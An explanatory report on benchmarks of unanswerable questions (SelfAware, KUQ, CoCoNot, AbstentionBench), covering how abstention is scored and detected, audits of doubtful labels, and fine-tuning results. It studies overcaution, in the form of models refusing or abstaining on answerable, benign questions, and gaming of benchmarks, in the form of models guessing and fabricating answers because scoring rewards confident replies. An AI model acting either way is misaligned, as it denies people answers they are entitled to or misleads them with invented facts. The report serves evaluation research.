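# Benchmarks of unanswerable questions: SelfAware and the classification of unknown answers, false premises, outdated facts and subjective questions

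## What makes a question unanswerable, and how abstention is scored

Benchmarks of unanswerable questions are test sets for language models in which some questions should not get a definite answer. An ordinary benchmark measures how often a model answers correctly. These also measure whether the model abstains when it has no definite answer to give. Reading-comprehension tests such as SQuAD 2.0 (2018) already included questions that the accompanying passage could not settle. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, objected that extra context could make such questions answerable, and released SelfAware, a collection of unanswerable questions from public websites.

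One SelfAware question is whether we are alone in the universe. The answer is unknown, so a good reply says that, perhaps with a brief summary of the evidence so far. "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" has a false premise, so "I don't know" would be a rather poor reply, and a good one would point out that leopards don't have wings.

Suppose a company changed its chief executive in March, a model's training data stopped in January, and somebody asks in June who runs the company. This question is outdated because the name in the training data was once right but no longer is. The model does well if it warns that its information ends in January, whether or not it also gives the old name. Another question in SelfAware, whether you would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea, is subjective, meaning it has no single right answer at any date. A good reply leaves the choice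 open and describes what might draw a person to each.

Questions of the last two kinds lack information needed to answer them. "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" has underspecified context because it omits the dog's weight. A useful reply asks for the weight or explains how to calculate the dose from it. "What is the legal drinking age?" has underspecified intent because the asker hasn't made clear which country they mean. The model can ask which one, or it can answer for several countries and label each.

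These six kinds, and the leopard and dog examples, come from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark that pools 20 datasets. They separate underspecified context from unknown answers by whether further details would help. Knowing the dog's weight would settle the dose, but no detail about the asker would settle whether there is alien life. They acknowledge that the kinds overlap. In the drinking-age question, for instance, the country could just as well be called a missing fact.

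### What counts as an abstention

An abstention is a reply that withholds a definite answer by admitting ignorance, stating uncertainty, correcting the question or asking for more information. It can still be long and helpful. Kirichenko and colleagues count a detailed reply as an abstention if it answers only some parts of a question, and for outdated questions they also accept an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the model's knowledge cut-off.

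*Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention more broadly, as any refusal to answer, including refusals because the answer could do harm. This report calls those safety refusals. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well have the information, so its refusal doesn't show whether it can recognize a gap in its knowledge or a fault in the question. Kirichenko and colleagues left out safety questions for this reason, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats ambiguous queries, limits of knowledge and safety as separate grounds for abstaining.

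Counting policy refusals as abstentions can badly distort a result. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,200 questions, had each model tag its reply as an answer, an admission of ignorance or a policy refusal. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, produced policy refusals on 67% of the test, although the questions covered topics such as science, medicine and general trivia. Pooling these refusals with abstentions would have made a muddled model look extremely cautious.

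The scoring also has a fourth outcome for output the program cannot read, such as an empty reply. If the tag is missing but the reply contains text, the strict scoring counts that text as an attempted answer, so garbled output earns no credit for abstaining.

A model that names Jane Austen as the author of *Middlemarch* has given a wrong answer, which is different from abstaining. Any definite answer to an unanswerable question is a failure, and the scorer has no correct answer to compare it with.

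### Scoring, with ten questions

A test of abstention needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones, because otherwise a program that always prints "I don't know" would get full marks. Meng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B abstained on all 213 of their unanswerable test questions, but also on 36% of the answerable ones. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, abstained on 92% of the unanswerable questions and only 6% of the answerable ones. Qwen3-8B scores higher if only the unanswerable questions count, but most users would probably prefer Qwen3.5-9B, which also answered more of the answerable questions correctly (48% against 34%).

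Four numbers describe this behaviour. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. F1 combines the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which stays low if either one is low. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. (The names vary. Recall is the "abstention rate" in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, and Meng and colleagues call recall "productive abstention" and over-abstention "unnecessary abstention".)

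Here are ten invented questions, with an imaginary model's replies:

| Question | Answerable? | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there life elsewhere in the Milky Way? | No | Nobody knows yet | Correct abstention |
| In what year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | No | 1935 | Missed abstention |
| Is tea better than coffee? | No | That depends on your taste | Correct abstention |
| A train leaves at noon and travels 300 km. When does it arrive? | No | How fast does it go? | Correct abstention |
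| What is the capital of Australia? | Yes | Canberra | Correct answer |
| How many legs does a spider have? | Yes | Eight | Correct answer |
| What is 17 × 6? | Yes | 102 | Correct answer |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | Yes | Jane Austen | Wrong answer |
| What is the chemical symbol for tungsten? | Yes | I'm not sure | Over-abstention |
| In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? | Yes | I can't say | Over-abstention |

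The model abstains on three of the four unanswerable questions, so recall is 3/4, or 0.75. Three of its five abstentions are correct, so precision is 3/5, or 0.60. F1 is 0.67. The model also abstains on two of the six answerable questions, so the over-abstention rate is 2/6, or 0.33.

None of these numbers reflects the mistake about *Middlemarch*. To count such mistakes, researchers either report accuracy on the answerable questions separately or use a combined score, such as the "reliability" of Meng and colleagues, which adds correct answers to correct abstentions and divides by the number of questions. Here, reliability is (3 + 3)/10, or 0.60.

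The program that always prints "I don't know" would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57 on these ten questions. Its F1 is worryingly close to the 0.67 of a model that attempts the task, but its over-abstention rate of 1 shows that it declines every answerable question.

Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If the test had 60 answerable questions instead of six and the model still abstained on a third of them, it would wrongly abstain on 20. Precision would drop to 3/23, or 0.13, though the model behaves the same. Recall and over-abstention would not change. Comparing F1 scores from two benchmarks with different mixes can therefore be misleading.

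### Detecting an abstention

Scoring abstention requires identifying which replies are abstentions, and when there are thousands of free-form replies, a program usually does this. The simplest method searches for set phrases such as "I don't know" or "I cannot answer". It takes little computation and anyone can repeat it exactly. But it misses a reply that corrects a false premise, such as "Leopards don't have wings", and no list of phrases is long enough to catch every correction and every request for detail.

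Text similarity can detect uncertainty without requiring an exact match in wording. Yin and colleagues collected sentences that express uncertainty, then compared each reply with them using SimCSE, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers. A reply counted as uncertain if any piece of it had a similarity above 0.75 to any reference sentence. The reference sentences all came from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT families, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that other models may express uncertainty in ways the collection misses.

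The third method gives the question and the reply to another language model, an LLM judge, with written instructions on what an abstention looks like. This method best handles the variety of good replies above, which is why Kirichenko and colleagues chose it over text similarity. Their judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge with the same instructions. However, LLM judges make mistakes, and an error rate of 12% is larger than some of the differences between models that people want to measure.

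### The case against accuracy-only scoring

These benchmarks score abstention mainly because most others give a model no reason to abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a student taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns none. Guessing is still better when the chance is only 1%. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the model's beliefs, and acknowledge that the proof is trivial.

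When a benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that guesses when unsure scores higher than an otherwise identical model that always signals its uncertainty correctly. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no such credit. The exception, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but they suspect that even there an admission of ignorance may score below a decent-looking reply that contains fabrications.

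There is some evidence that the way abstention is scored matters in practice. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) looked at results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

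Four leading models were then tested with a simple filter, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the filter cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, but it raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when scoring deducted a point for each error. The other three models also lost accuracy and scored higher under the penalty, so a developer who judges by accuracy would reject the filter.

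Their remedy is to tell the model, in the question itself, what a mistake costs. Say a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5 an error costs one point; at 0.9 it costs nine. (At 0.75 it costs three. The 2025 paper gives two, apparently a slip, and the 2026 paper has three.) When errors cost three points or more, all four models scored below zero without the filter, so they would have done better to abstain on everything.

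This is a good argument about incentives, though the two papers assert that benchmark scores steer developers more than they measure how far this happens. The argument also supports benchmarks of unanswerable questions less directly than one might expect. Kalai and colleagues think that adding more specialised tests will not be enough while the main ones reward guesses, and would rather change how the main ones are scored. Their proof also assumes that some definite answer is correct. When a question has no correct answer, accuracy-only scoring gives zero to both a guess and an abstention, so a model has no reason to prefer either. Benchmarks of unanswerable questions give the point to the abstention, which creates a reason to abstain.

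The standard example in the 2025 paper is a question that has an answer. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai could have answered correctly, but nobody knows whether we are alone in the universe. Wen and colleagues distinguish these two cases by scoring separately how answerable a question is and how confident a model can be in its own reply. Most benchmarks of unanswerable questions give each question a single label and use it for every model. A few first test what the particular model can answer, then label the questions accordingly.

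## The SelfAware dataset: public questions labelled by annotators

Like some other benchmarks, SelfAware gives each question a single label, either answerable or unanswerable. Its main predecessor was Known Unknowns, a small task in BIG-bench (2022), which is a large collection of tests for language models. Known Unknowns has 23 pairs of questions, with one answerable and one unanswerable question in each pair. The model chooses between two options for each question. *ThinkSum* (2022) gives the example "How often did Abraham Lincoln cut his toenails?", with the options "Every Saturday night" and "Unknown". For an answerable question, the options are the correct answer and "Unknown".

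Yin and colleagues considered this set too small and idiosyncratic. They note that models barely beat random guessing on it, but 46 questions are too few to show much, since a model that guesses at random could easily score anywhere from 36% to 64%. The format also always offers "Unknown" as an answer, so it doesn't test whether a model would abstain unprompted. Yin and colleagues wanted more questions, of more kinds, that people commonly ask, and wanted models to reply in their own words.

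### Collecting the questions

Yin and colleagues gathered 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora, where users ask each other questions, and HowStuffWorks, which publishes popular explanations. Three annotators, who could use search engines, judged each candidate independently. Yin and colleagues kept only the 1,032 candidates (36%) that all three judged unanswerable.

Requiring all three annotators to agree is a sensible way to remove doubtful cases, but it can't catch a mistake they all make. Yin and colleagues don't report how often the annotators disagreed, so it is unclear whether the 1,826 rejected questions were mostly borderline or plainly answerable.

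The 2,337 answerable questions come from three existing datasets: 1,487 from SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia passages; 668 from TriviaQA; and 182 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Yin and colleagues picked the questions closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones using SimCSE, a text-similarity model they also use for scoring. This makes it harder for a model to separate the two groups by topic alone. A model may still be able to classify many questions by their wording, and *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that sorting SelfAware's questions depends more on reading comprehension than on self-knowledge.

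Yin and colleagues thought it plausible that language models had the knowledge needed for the questions labelled answerable, because Wikipedia contains the answers and the models train on Wikipedia. They chose roughly two answerable questions for each unanswerable one to reflect the real world, but they give no count of real questions to support that ratio.

### The five categories

Yin and colleagues describe five reasons why a question in SelfAware has no definite answer:

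| Category | Share | Example (some shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Completely subjective | 27% | Would you rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea? |
| No scientific consensus | 25% | Are we alone in the universe? |
| Philosophical | 23% | How come god was born from nothingness? |
| Imagination | 15% | What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050? |
| Too many variables | 10% | John has earned 24 dollars and spends 3 or 5 a week. How long will the money last? |

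"Imagination" here means speculation about the future. This category and "no scientific consensus" cover unknown answers, and "too many variables" is a case of underspecified context. The philosophical questions are harder to classify because some may have an answer that nobody has established, while others may depend on what a person believes.

The shares come from a manual review of 100 randomly chosen unanswerable questions, so the 10% for "too many variables" is ten questions. The true share could be from about 5% to 17%, or between 57 and 180 questions in the whole dataset. The order of the top three categories could easily change with another sample.

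The dataset labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable, so a researcher has to sort all 1,032 unanswerable questions by category before comparing how a model handles the subjective and scientific ones.

False premises and outdated facts are not among the five categories, but the dataset includes some questions with doubtful premises. The philosophical example assumes that a god exists and was born. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) quotes another SelfAware question, "where are all aliens located?", which assumes that aliens exist. A model could reasonably question the premise or say "nobody knows", but the dataset doesn't record which fault the annotators had in mind.

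Questions about the future have nearly the opposite problem from outdated facts, because they can become answerable. Nobody can say today what the fastest transport in 2050 will be, but in 2051 people will be able to look it up, and the "unanswerable" label will be wrong.

### Checking two of the labels

The example about John is labelled unanswerable for having "too many variables", but the only missing fact is which of two amounts he spends each week. He made 6 dollars mowing lawns and 18 dollars weeding, so he has 24 dollars. The money would last 8 weeks at 3 dollars a week, or 4.8 weeks at 5 dollars a week.

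The label is defensible if it means that no single number is correct. But a conditional answer such as "eight weeks at 3 dollars, just under five at 5" is surely better than "the answer is unknown". A benchmark that rewards only the second reply encourages models to give the worse answer to this question.

A problem that Yin and colleagues wrote for their prompts is worse. A class of 39 students and "several teachers" is going on a trip in buses that seat 20 each, and the question is how many buses they need. The model answer is that the number is unknown, because two buses are enough with one teacher but not with more. However, "several" rules out one teacher, and three buses leave room for up to 21, so the answer is three unless there are more than 21 teachers.

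Two examples are too few to show how many of the 1,032 labels are doubtful. "Too many variables" is also the smallest category, and most questions in the other four, such as the one about alien life, don't have this problem. But arithmetic problems are the easiest to check, and both of these published examples allow a more definite reply than their labels suggest.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, argue that a model should explain why a question has no definite answer. They cite Yin and colleagues among those who only detect an unanswerable question and return a stock reply. An explanation helps the user and is also better evidence that the model has recognized what is wrong with the question.

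### How the scoring works

The similarity scoring that Yin and colleagues used has four steps.

1. They put 100 randomly chosen SelfAware questions to the GPT-3 and InstructGPT models and picked out 16 uncertain sentences by hand. These include "The answer is unknown", "There is much debate", "It is difficult to predict" and "I'm not sure". They converted the sentences to lower case and removed the punctuation.
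2. They cut each new reply into overlapping pieces with a sliding window of length 5 (presumably five words), because comparing a long reply with a short reference sentence can distort the similarity.
3. SimCSE compared each piece t with the reference sentences u₁ to u₁₆, and the reply counted as uncertain if

$$\max_i f_{\text{sim}}(t, u_i) > 0.75$$

for at least one piece.

4. They treated unanswerable questions as the positive cases and computed F1.

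For example, the reply "It is impossible to know whether we are alone" counts as uncertain because its first window, "it is impossible to know", matches a reference sentence exactly, giving a similarity of 1.

The method can miss good replies because none of the 16 sentences corrects a premise, asks for a missing fact or makes the answer depend on the person asking. The conditional answer about John resembles none of them, so the method would probably count it as a definite answer and therefore as a failure.

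The matching can also mistake a correct answer for an abstention, because a five-word window leaves out the surrounding context. Suppose a model correctly names Norway as the home of a certain cheese and adds that "it is not known for wine". The window "it is not known for" is very close to the reference sentence "It is not known".

To choose the threshold, Yin and colleagues generated 100 replies with text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, and marked the uncertain ones by hand. At a threshold of 0.75, the scorer found 85% of the uncertain replies with no false positives. At 0.70 it found 90%, but precision dropped to 89%. At 0.95 it found only 70%.

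These results are decent for such a simple method, but they probably overstate how well it works, since the test replies came from the same family of models as the reference sentences. The sample was also small. Recall changes in steps of five points across the thresholds, which suggests that only about 20 of the replies were uncertain, so a single reply may have decided the choice between 0.75 and 0.80.

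### Results from 2023

Yin and colleagues tested 20 models with three kinds of prompt. The direct prompt contained only the question. The instruction prompt added that "The answer is unknown" is a suitable reply to an unanswerable or unknowable question. The third prompt gave six worked examples, three answerable and three unanswerable, before the question.

All three changes studied were associated with higher F1. Larger GPT-3 and InstructGPT models scored higher than smaller ones under every prompt. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also helped. InstructGPT models beat GPT-3 models, and Vicuna-13B, a tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, beat the untuned LLaMA-65B, which has five times as many parameters. Worked examples raised the F1 of davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, by 27.96% over the direct prompt, nearly closing its gap with related instruction-tuned models.

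The prompts may raise a model's score without making it better at spotting unanswerable questions. The instruction prompt suggests the exact words of a reference sentence, and the unanswerable worked examples all end with those words. A model that had been saying "that depends on the number of teachers" might switch to "the answer is unknown" and score higher for the wording alone. Some of the gain is probably real, since the examples also show a model what kind of question is unanswerable, but the scoring can't separate the two effects.

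GPT-4 did best with the instruction prompt, at 75.47%. Two volunteers, who had 30 minutes to judge 100 questions, averaged 84.93%. Yin and colleagues concluded that the best model did noticeably worse than people.

This conclusion is uncertain because GPT-4, unlike the other models, answered only a random sample of 100 questions, of which about 31 should be unanswerable given the proportion in SelfAware. By a rough calculation, its F1 score has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The volunteers' score also has sampling error, so the 9.5-point difference could well be due to chance.

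The human score also seems to contain a mistake. Yin and colleagues report a recall of 78.26% for one volunteer and 76.81% for the other. The only number of positive cases up to 100 that gives both percentages is 69, of which the volunteers found 54 and 53. The precision figures also fit these counts (54 out of 59 and 53 out of 55). But a random sample of 100 SelfAware questions should contain about 31 unanswerable questions and 69 answerable ones.

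The most likely explanation is that Yin and colleagues scored the volunteers with the answerable questions as the positive cases, the reverse of what they describe. With the unanswerable questions as the positive cases, the volunteers' F1 scores are 72% and 76%. Their average of 74% is about the same as GPT-4's 75%, so the humans no longer lead.

The volunteers may also have received an unusual sample with 69 unanswerable questions. In that case, calling every question unanswerable would have scored 82%, which makes 84.93% much less impressive. Either way, the two published numbers are not comparable.

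GPT-4 correctly answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions, compared with 10.61% for text-davinci-001 and 2.48% for text-ada-001, the smallest InstructGPT model. So even the best model of the time couldn't answer many of the questions labelled "answerable". The 42.64% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way because the sample held only about 70 answerable questions.

The published percentages fit a sample in which GPT-4 abstained on 20 of 32 unanswerable questions and one of 68 answerable ones. If that reconstruction is right, GPT-4 and the volunteers had similar F1 scores, but GPT-4 answered 12 unanswerable questions, while the volunteers called 15 or 16 answerable questions unanswerable.

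### What a model that always abstains would score

A program that abstains on every question in SelfAware has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1,032/3,369, or 0.31. Its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1032}{3369 + 1032} = 0.469,$$

or 46.9%. Any F1 on the full dataset should be compared with this number instead of with zero. On KUQ, a dataset from *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) with 3,437 unknown and 3,447 known questions, the same program would score 66.6%, because a larger share of the questions are unanswerable. An F1 of 60% is therefore a modest success on SelfAware and worse than useless on KUQ.

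*Knowledge of Knowledge* reports F1 scores of 46.9% or lower on SelfAware for several Llama 2 models. A program that labels every question unanswerable would score 46.9%, so by this measure those models did no better.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates answerable from unanswerable reading-comprehension questions, then tests the same pattern on both the answerable and unanswerable questions in SelfAware. With a calibrated cut-off, F1 was between 71.3% and 78.67%, well above the baseline. Without calibration, it was between 46.03% and 56.74%, and the lowest score was just below that of always abstaining.

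### Later papers that use half of the dataset

Many later papers use only SelfAware's unanswerable questions or, less often, only its answerable ones. *DECK* (2026) uses 500 of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones, and counts a reply as correct if it matches a list of hedging phrases. *SKILL-RAG* (2025) apparently uses only the answerable questions, since its test set has 2,337 SelfAware questions, exactly the number that are answerable. The two papers may therefore have no SelfAware questions in common.

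Papers have reported abstention on SelfAware's unanswerable questions alone since at least *R-Tuning* (2023), which trains a model to express uncertainty on questions it got wrong before training. Three models tuned this way abstained on 91% to 97% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 5% to 35% for the same models with ordinary fine-tuning. It is unclear how much of this increase reflects better judgement, since a model that abstained on every question would score 100%.

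An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, report scores even closer to that ceiling. Their method, GeoDe, trains a model to abstain using only questions where its internal state gives a clear signal about whether it knows the answer. They compared GeoDe with R-Tuning and with Probe-Tuning, which uses the same kind of signal but keeps the unclear cases. These are the rates of abstention on SelfAware's unanswerable questions:

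| Method | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 50.9% | 74.4% |
| R-Tuning | 98.1% | 82.6% |
| Probe-Tuning (two versions) | 99.7%, 99.7% | 84.1%, 80.6% |
| GeoDe (two versions) | 99.2%, 98.7% | 88.3%, 86.9% |

All five tuned versions of Llama3-8B score above 98%. The best and worst differ by about 17 questions out of 1,032, so there's little left for SelfAware to measure here.

Some of these abstentions are probably indiscriminate. An and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training risks making a model refuse questions that it could previously answer, and their results on other datasets also suggest this. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, they computed an F1 for how well each model answers the questions that it got right before training. Llama3-8B scored 61.4 with only a prompt, 47.0 after R-Tuning and 54.0 with the better version of GeoDe. R-Tuning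 seems to have reached its 98.1% on SelfAware partly by giving up good answers, while GeoDe gave up fewer.

Shi and colleagues found a similar increase with reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. After standard training on maths problems, four models abstained on 1% to 16% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, the rates rose to between 35% and 99%.

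The tests for side effects covered only mathematics, where accuracy fell by up to 10 percentage points. It is therefore unclear whether a model that has learned to say "I don't know" to 99% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions would also say it to answerable trivia questions. Testing the model on SelfAware's answerable questions would have been the obvious way to check.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, explicitly follow Shi and colleagues in reporting only the unanswerable half. Abstain-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, that they trained to abstain and then explain what is missing. It abstained on 91.4% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, the highest rate in their comparison. Fortunately, they also ran the same models on both kinds of question in Abstain-Test, their own test of about 2,900 questions:

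| Model | SelfAware: abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstain-Test: abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstain-Test: over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 91.4% | 68.1% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.3% | 9.4% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1% | 58.4% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 47.2% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.8% | 52.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62.7% | 56.9% | 11.5% |
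| Llama3.1 8B | 49.8% | 33.8% | 8.5% |

Qwen2.5 3B has the second-highest score on SelfAware before any special training, ahead of far larger models, but it recognizes the fewest unanswerable questions on Abstain-Test. The two models that score highest on SelfAware also abstain most often on answerable questions in Abstain-Test, while Llama3.1 8B, which scores lowest on SelfAware, is tied for abstaining on them least often.

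A high score on SelfAware's unanswerable questions may partly reflect a general readiness to say "I don't know". Alternatively, these questions may be easier to recognize as unanswerable than those in Abstain-Test, many of which are maths problems with a missing fact, and a small model may manage only SelfAware's. Seven models are too few to decide between these explanations, but running them on SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions would be an easy way to find out.

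## Questions written to fit a category, and how the classifications compare

Yin and colleagues categorized only a sample of 100 SelfAware questions, and did so after collecting them. Other researchers instead choose the categories first, then ask people or language models to write questions for each one. Every question then comes with a stated reason why it has no definite answer, and the researchers can make each category as large as they need.

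### KUQ: crowd workers write to a category

Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues built KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions) for *Knowledge of Knowledge*. They began with uncategorized questions from the web and from crowd workers, and derived six categories from their common features. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks. Each worker received a category with some examples, wrote a question that fitted it, and explained why the answer is unknown.

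| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | 676 | How do you describe happiness? |
| Future unknown | 659 | What will be the top performing stock in 10 years? |
| Ambiguous | 577 | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? |
| Counterfactual | 568 | What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War? |
| False assumption | 520 | Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected? |
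| Unsolved problem | 437 | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? |

KUQ calls all 3,437 of these questions "unknown", although only the future and unsolved questions ask for something that nobody has established.

The largest category in KUQ is about one and a half times the size of the smallest, so a researcher can compare how a model handles each kind of question. Even in the smallest category, which has 437 questions, an abstention rate has a margin of error of less than five percentage points either way. But the category sizes reflect what the workers were told to write rather than what people usually ask, so a model's average score on KUQ is a poor guide to how often it would go wrong in ordinary use.

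Three workers then chose a category for each question, with "known question" as a seventh option, and the majority decided. This is a weaker check than SelfAware's, which required all three annotators to agree. Workers saw the suggested category on the form, with instructions to select it if they agreed. They earned 25 cents for a task meant to take a minute at most, so many probably accepted the suggestion without much thought. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute some of the categories, but don't report how often the three workers disagreed.

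The 3,447 answerable questions come from SQuAD (1,928), TriviaQA (854) and HotpotQA (665). As with SelfAware, SimCSE matched them to the unanswerable questions.

### Fine-tuning on KUQ

The scoring also resembles SelfAware's, with 16 reference phrases, but Amayuelas and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model. At that threshold, the share of answerable questions on which the model hedged equals the share of unanswerable questions on which it didn't. This share is the equal error rate, and random guessing would give 50%. Finding the threshold requires the test labels, so the scores slightly overstate the models' performance.

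GPT-4 had an equal error rate of 25.1% and an F1 of 76.2%, slightly above GPT-3.5's F1 of 74.7%. The base version of Llama 2 70B, which has had no chat training, had an equal error rate of 48.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Among the Llama models, the 7B had the highest F1 in both the base and chat versions, which doesn't support the statement by Amayuelas and colleagues that bigger models tended to do better.

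They then fine-tuned four of the Llama 2 models on KUQ. For answerable questions, the training text gave the answer. For unanswerable ones, it said that the question may be unknown and gave the worker's explanation. These are the scores before and after:

| Model | F1 on KUQ | F1 on SelfAware | Accuracy on KUQ's answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.1% → 68.5% | 45.4% → 59.5% | 25% → 21% |
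| Llama 2 13B | 51.2% → 73.5% | 36.2% → 68.6% | 15% → 24% |
| Llama 2 7B-Chat | 74.2% → 74.2% | 65.9% → 61.5% | 30% → 21% |
| Llama 2 13B-Chat | 54.5% → 78.8% | 46.9% → 73.9% | 33% → 22% |

Three of the four models improved a lot on KUQ, and 13B-Chat overtook GPT-4. The same three also improved on SelfAware, which they had not been trained on. The fourth model, 7B-Chat, had a lower F1 score on SelfAware, though its equal error rate there improved from 31.9% to 27.7%.

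The answerable questions in both datasets come from the same three sources, so the improvement on SelfAware is weaker evidence than it looks that the models learned something general. A model that learned to answer anything phrased like a SQuAD or TriviaQA question, and to hedge on everything else, would do well on both datasets.

The datasets may also overlap. Wen and colleagues' survey lists SelfAware and BIG-bench among KUQ's sources, while Amayuelas and colleagues attribute all 3,437 unanswerable questions to crowd workers. If the survey is right, the models may have been trained on some of the questions later used to test them.

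Amayuelas and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on answerable questions as small, and suggest that the models had started to hedge on questions they could answer. The loss was small for the 7B base model, but both chat models lost about a third of their correct answers. The training made 7B-Chat worse overall, since its accuracy fell by nine points and its F1 on KUQ didn't change. The 13B base model's accuracy rose, perhaps because the training taught it to answer questions in the expected form.

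Fine-tuning had also trained the models on the kind of wording that the scorer detects. Human evaluators agreed with the scorer on 90% of replies from the original 7B-Chat and 96% from the fine-tuned version. Amayuelas and colleagues expected this difference because of that training. Some of the increase in F1 may therefore come from clearer phrasing.

### CoCoNot: requests a model should not simply comply with

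Faeze Brahman and colleagues released CoCoNot in 2024. It covers unanswerable questions and other requests that a model has good reason not to comply with. Kirichenko and colleagues, who reuse much of CoCoNot in AbstentionBench, list nine subsets: unknowns, false presumptions, temporal, subjective, humanizing, incomprehensible, underspecified, unsupported and safety.

Some of these categories have no equivalent in SelfAware or KUQ. "Can you translate this audio file from Italian to English for me?" is an unsupported request, since a text-only model can't hear the file. "Doable computer circle forest" is an incomprehensible one, though OLMo 7B, a small open model, described it as "a virtual forest-like interface". Humanizing requests treat the model as a person, for instance one who knows the user.

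According to Wen and colleagues, the test set has about 1,000 prompts. Language models wrote them to fit the classification, GPT-4 wrote suitable replies, and people checked the results. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the prompts as "predominantly" model-written. The underspecified ones come from SituatedQA, an existing set of questions whose answers depend on time or place.

Models should respond to all of these prompts with some kind of abstention or refusal. CoCoNot therefore also includes a separate contrast set of requests that models should comply with, to detect models that refuse too often.

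Wen and colleagues report that when Brahman and colleagues fine-tuned whole models to decline such requests, the models refused too often and lost some of their general abilities. LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, reduced both problems and still improved abstention. However, the chat models that Amayuelas and colleagues trained with LoRA still lost a third of their correct answers.

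The training data for Tülu 3, a family of open models, now includes CoCoNot's training examples. Kirichenko and colleagues warn that this makes abstention scores harder to interpret for the Tülu and OLMo models, which were trained on similar prompts. *RefusalBench* (2025) argues more broadly that models can memorize or overfit any fixed set of questions, and generates new test items to reduce the problem.

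### Lining up the four classifications

Kirichenko and colleagues had to fit KUQ and CoCoNot into AbstentionBench's six kinds, so most of the comparison below follows their choices. They left SelfAware out because its questions have no category labels, so its column follows Yin and colleagues' descriptions.

| AbstentionBench | SelfAware | KUQ | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No scientific consensus; imagination; some philosophical | Unsolved problem; future unknown | Unknowns; unsupported |
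| False premise | None | False assumption | False presumptions |
| Outdated ("stale") | None | None | Temporal |
| Subjective | Completely subjective; some philosophical | Controversial | Subjective; humanizing |
| Underspecified context | Too many variables | None | None |
| Underspecified intent | None | Ambiguous | Incomprehensible; underspecified |
| Left out | (whole dataset) | Counterfactual | Safety |

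(The place of "temporal" is an inference from its name, because the published key uses the letter S for both "stale" and "subjective".)

All four classifications include unknown answers and subjective questions. Neither SelfAware nor KUQ includes outdated questions, which is a serious gap if the aim is to test whether a model can identify the limits of its information.

Kirichenko and colleagues expected that SelfAware would have given results similar to KUQ's. That is plausible for the controversial, future and unsolved questions, which make up 52% of KUQ's unanswerable half. But KUQ's false-assumption, counterfactual and ambiguous questions have no close match in SelfAware.

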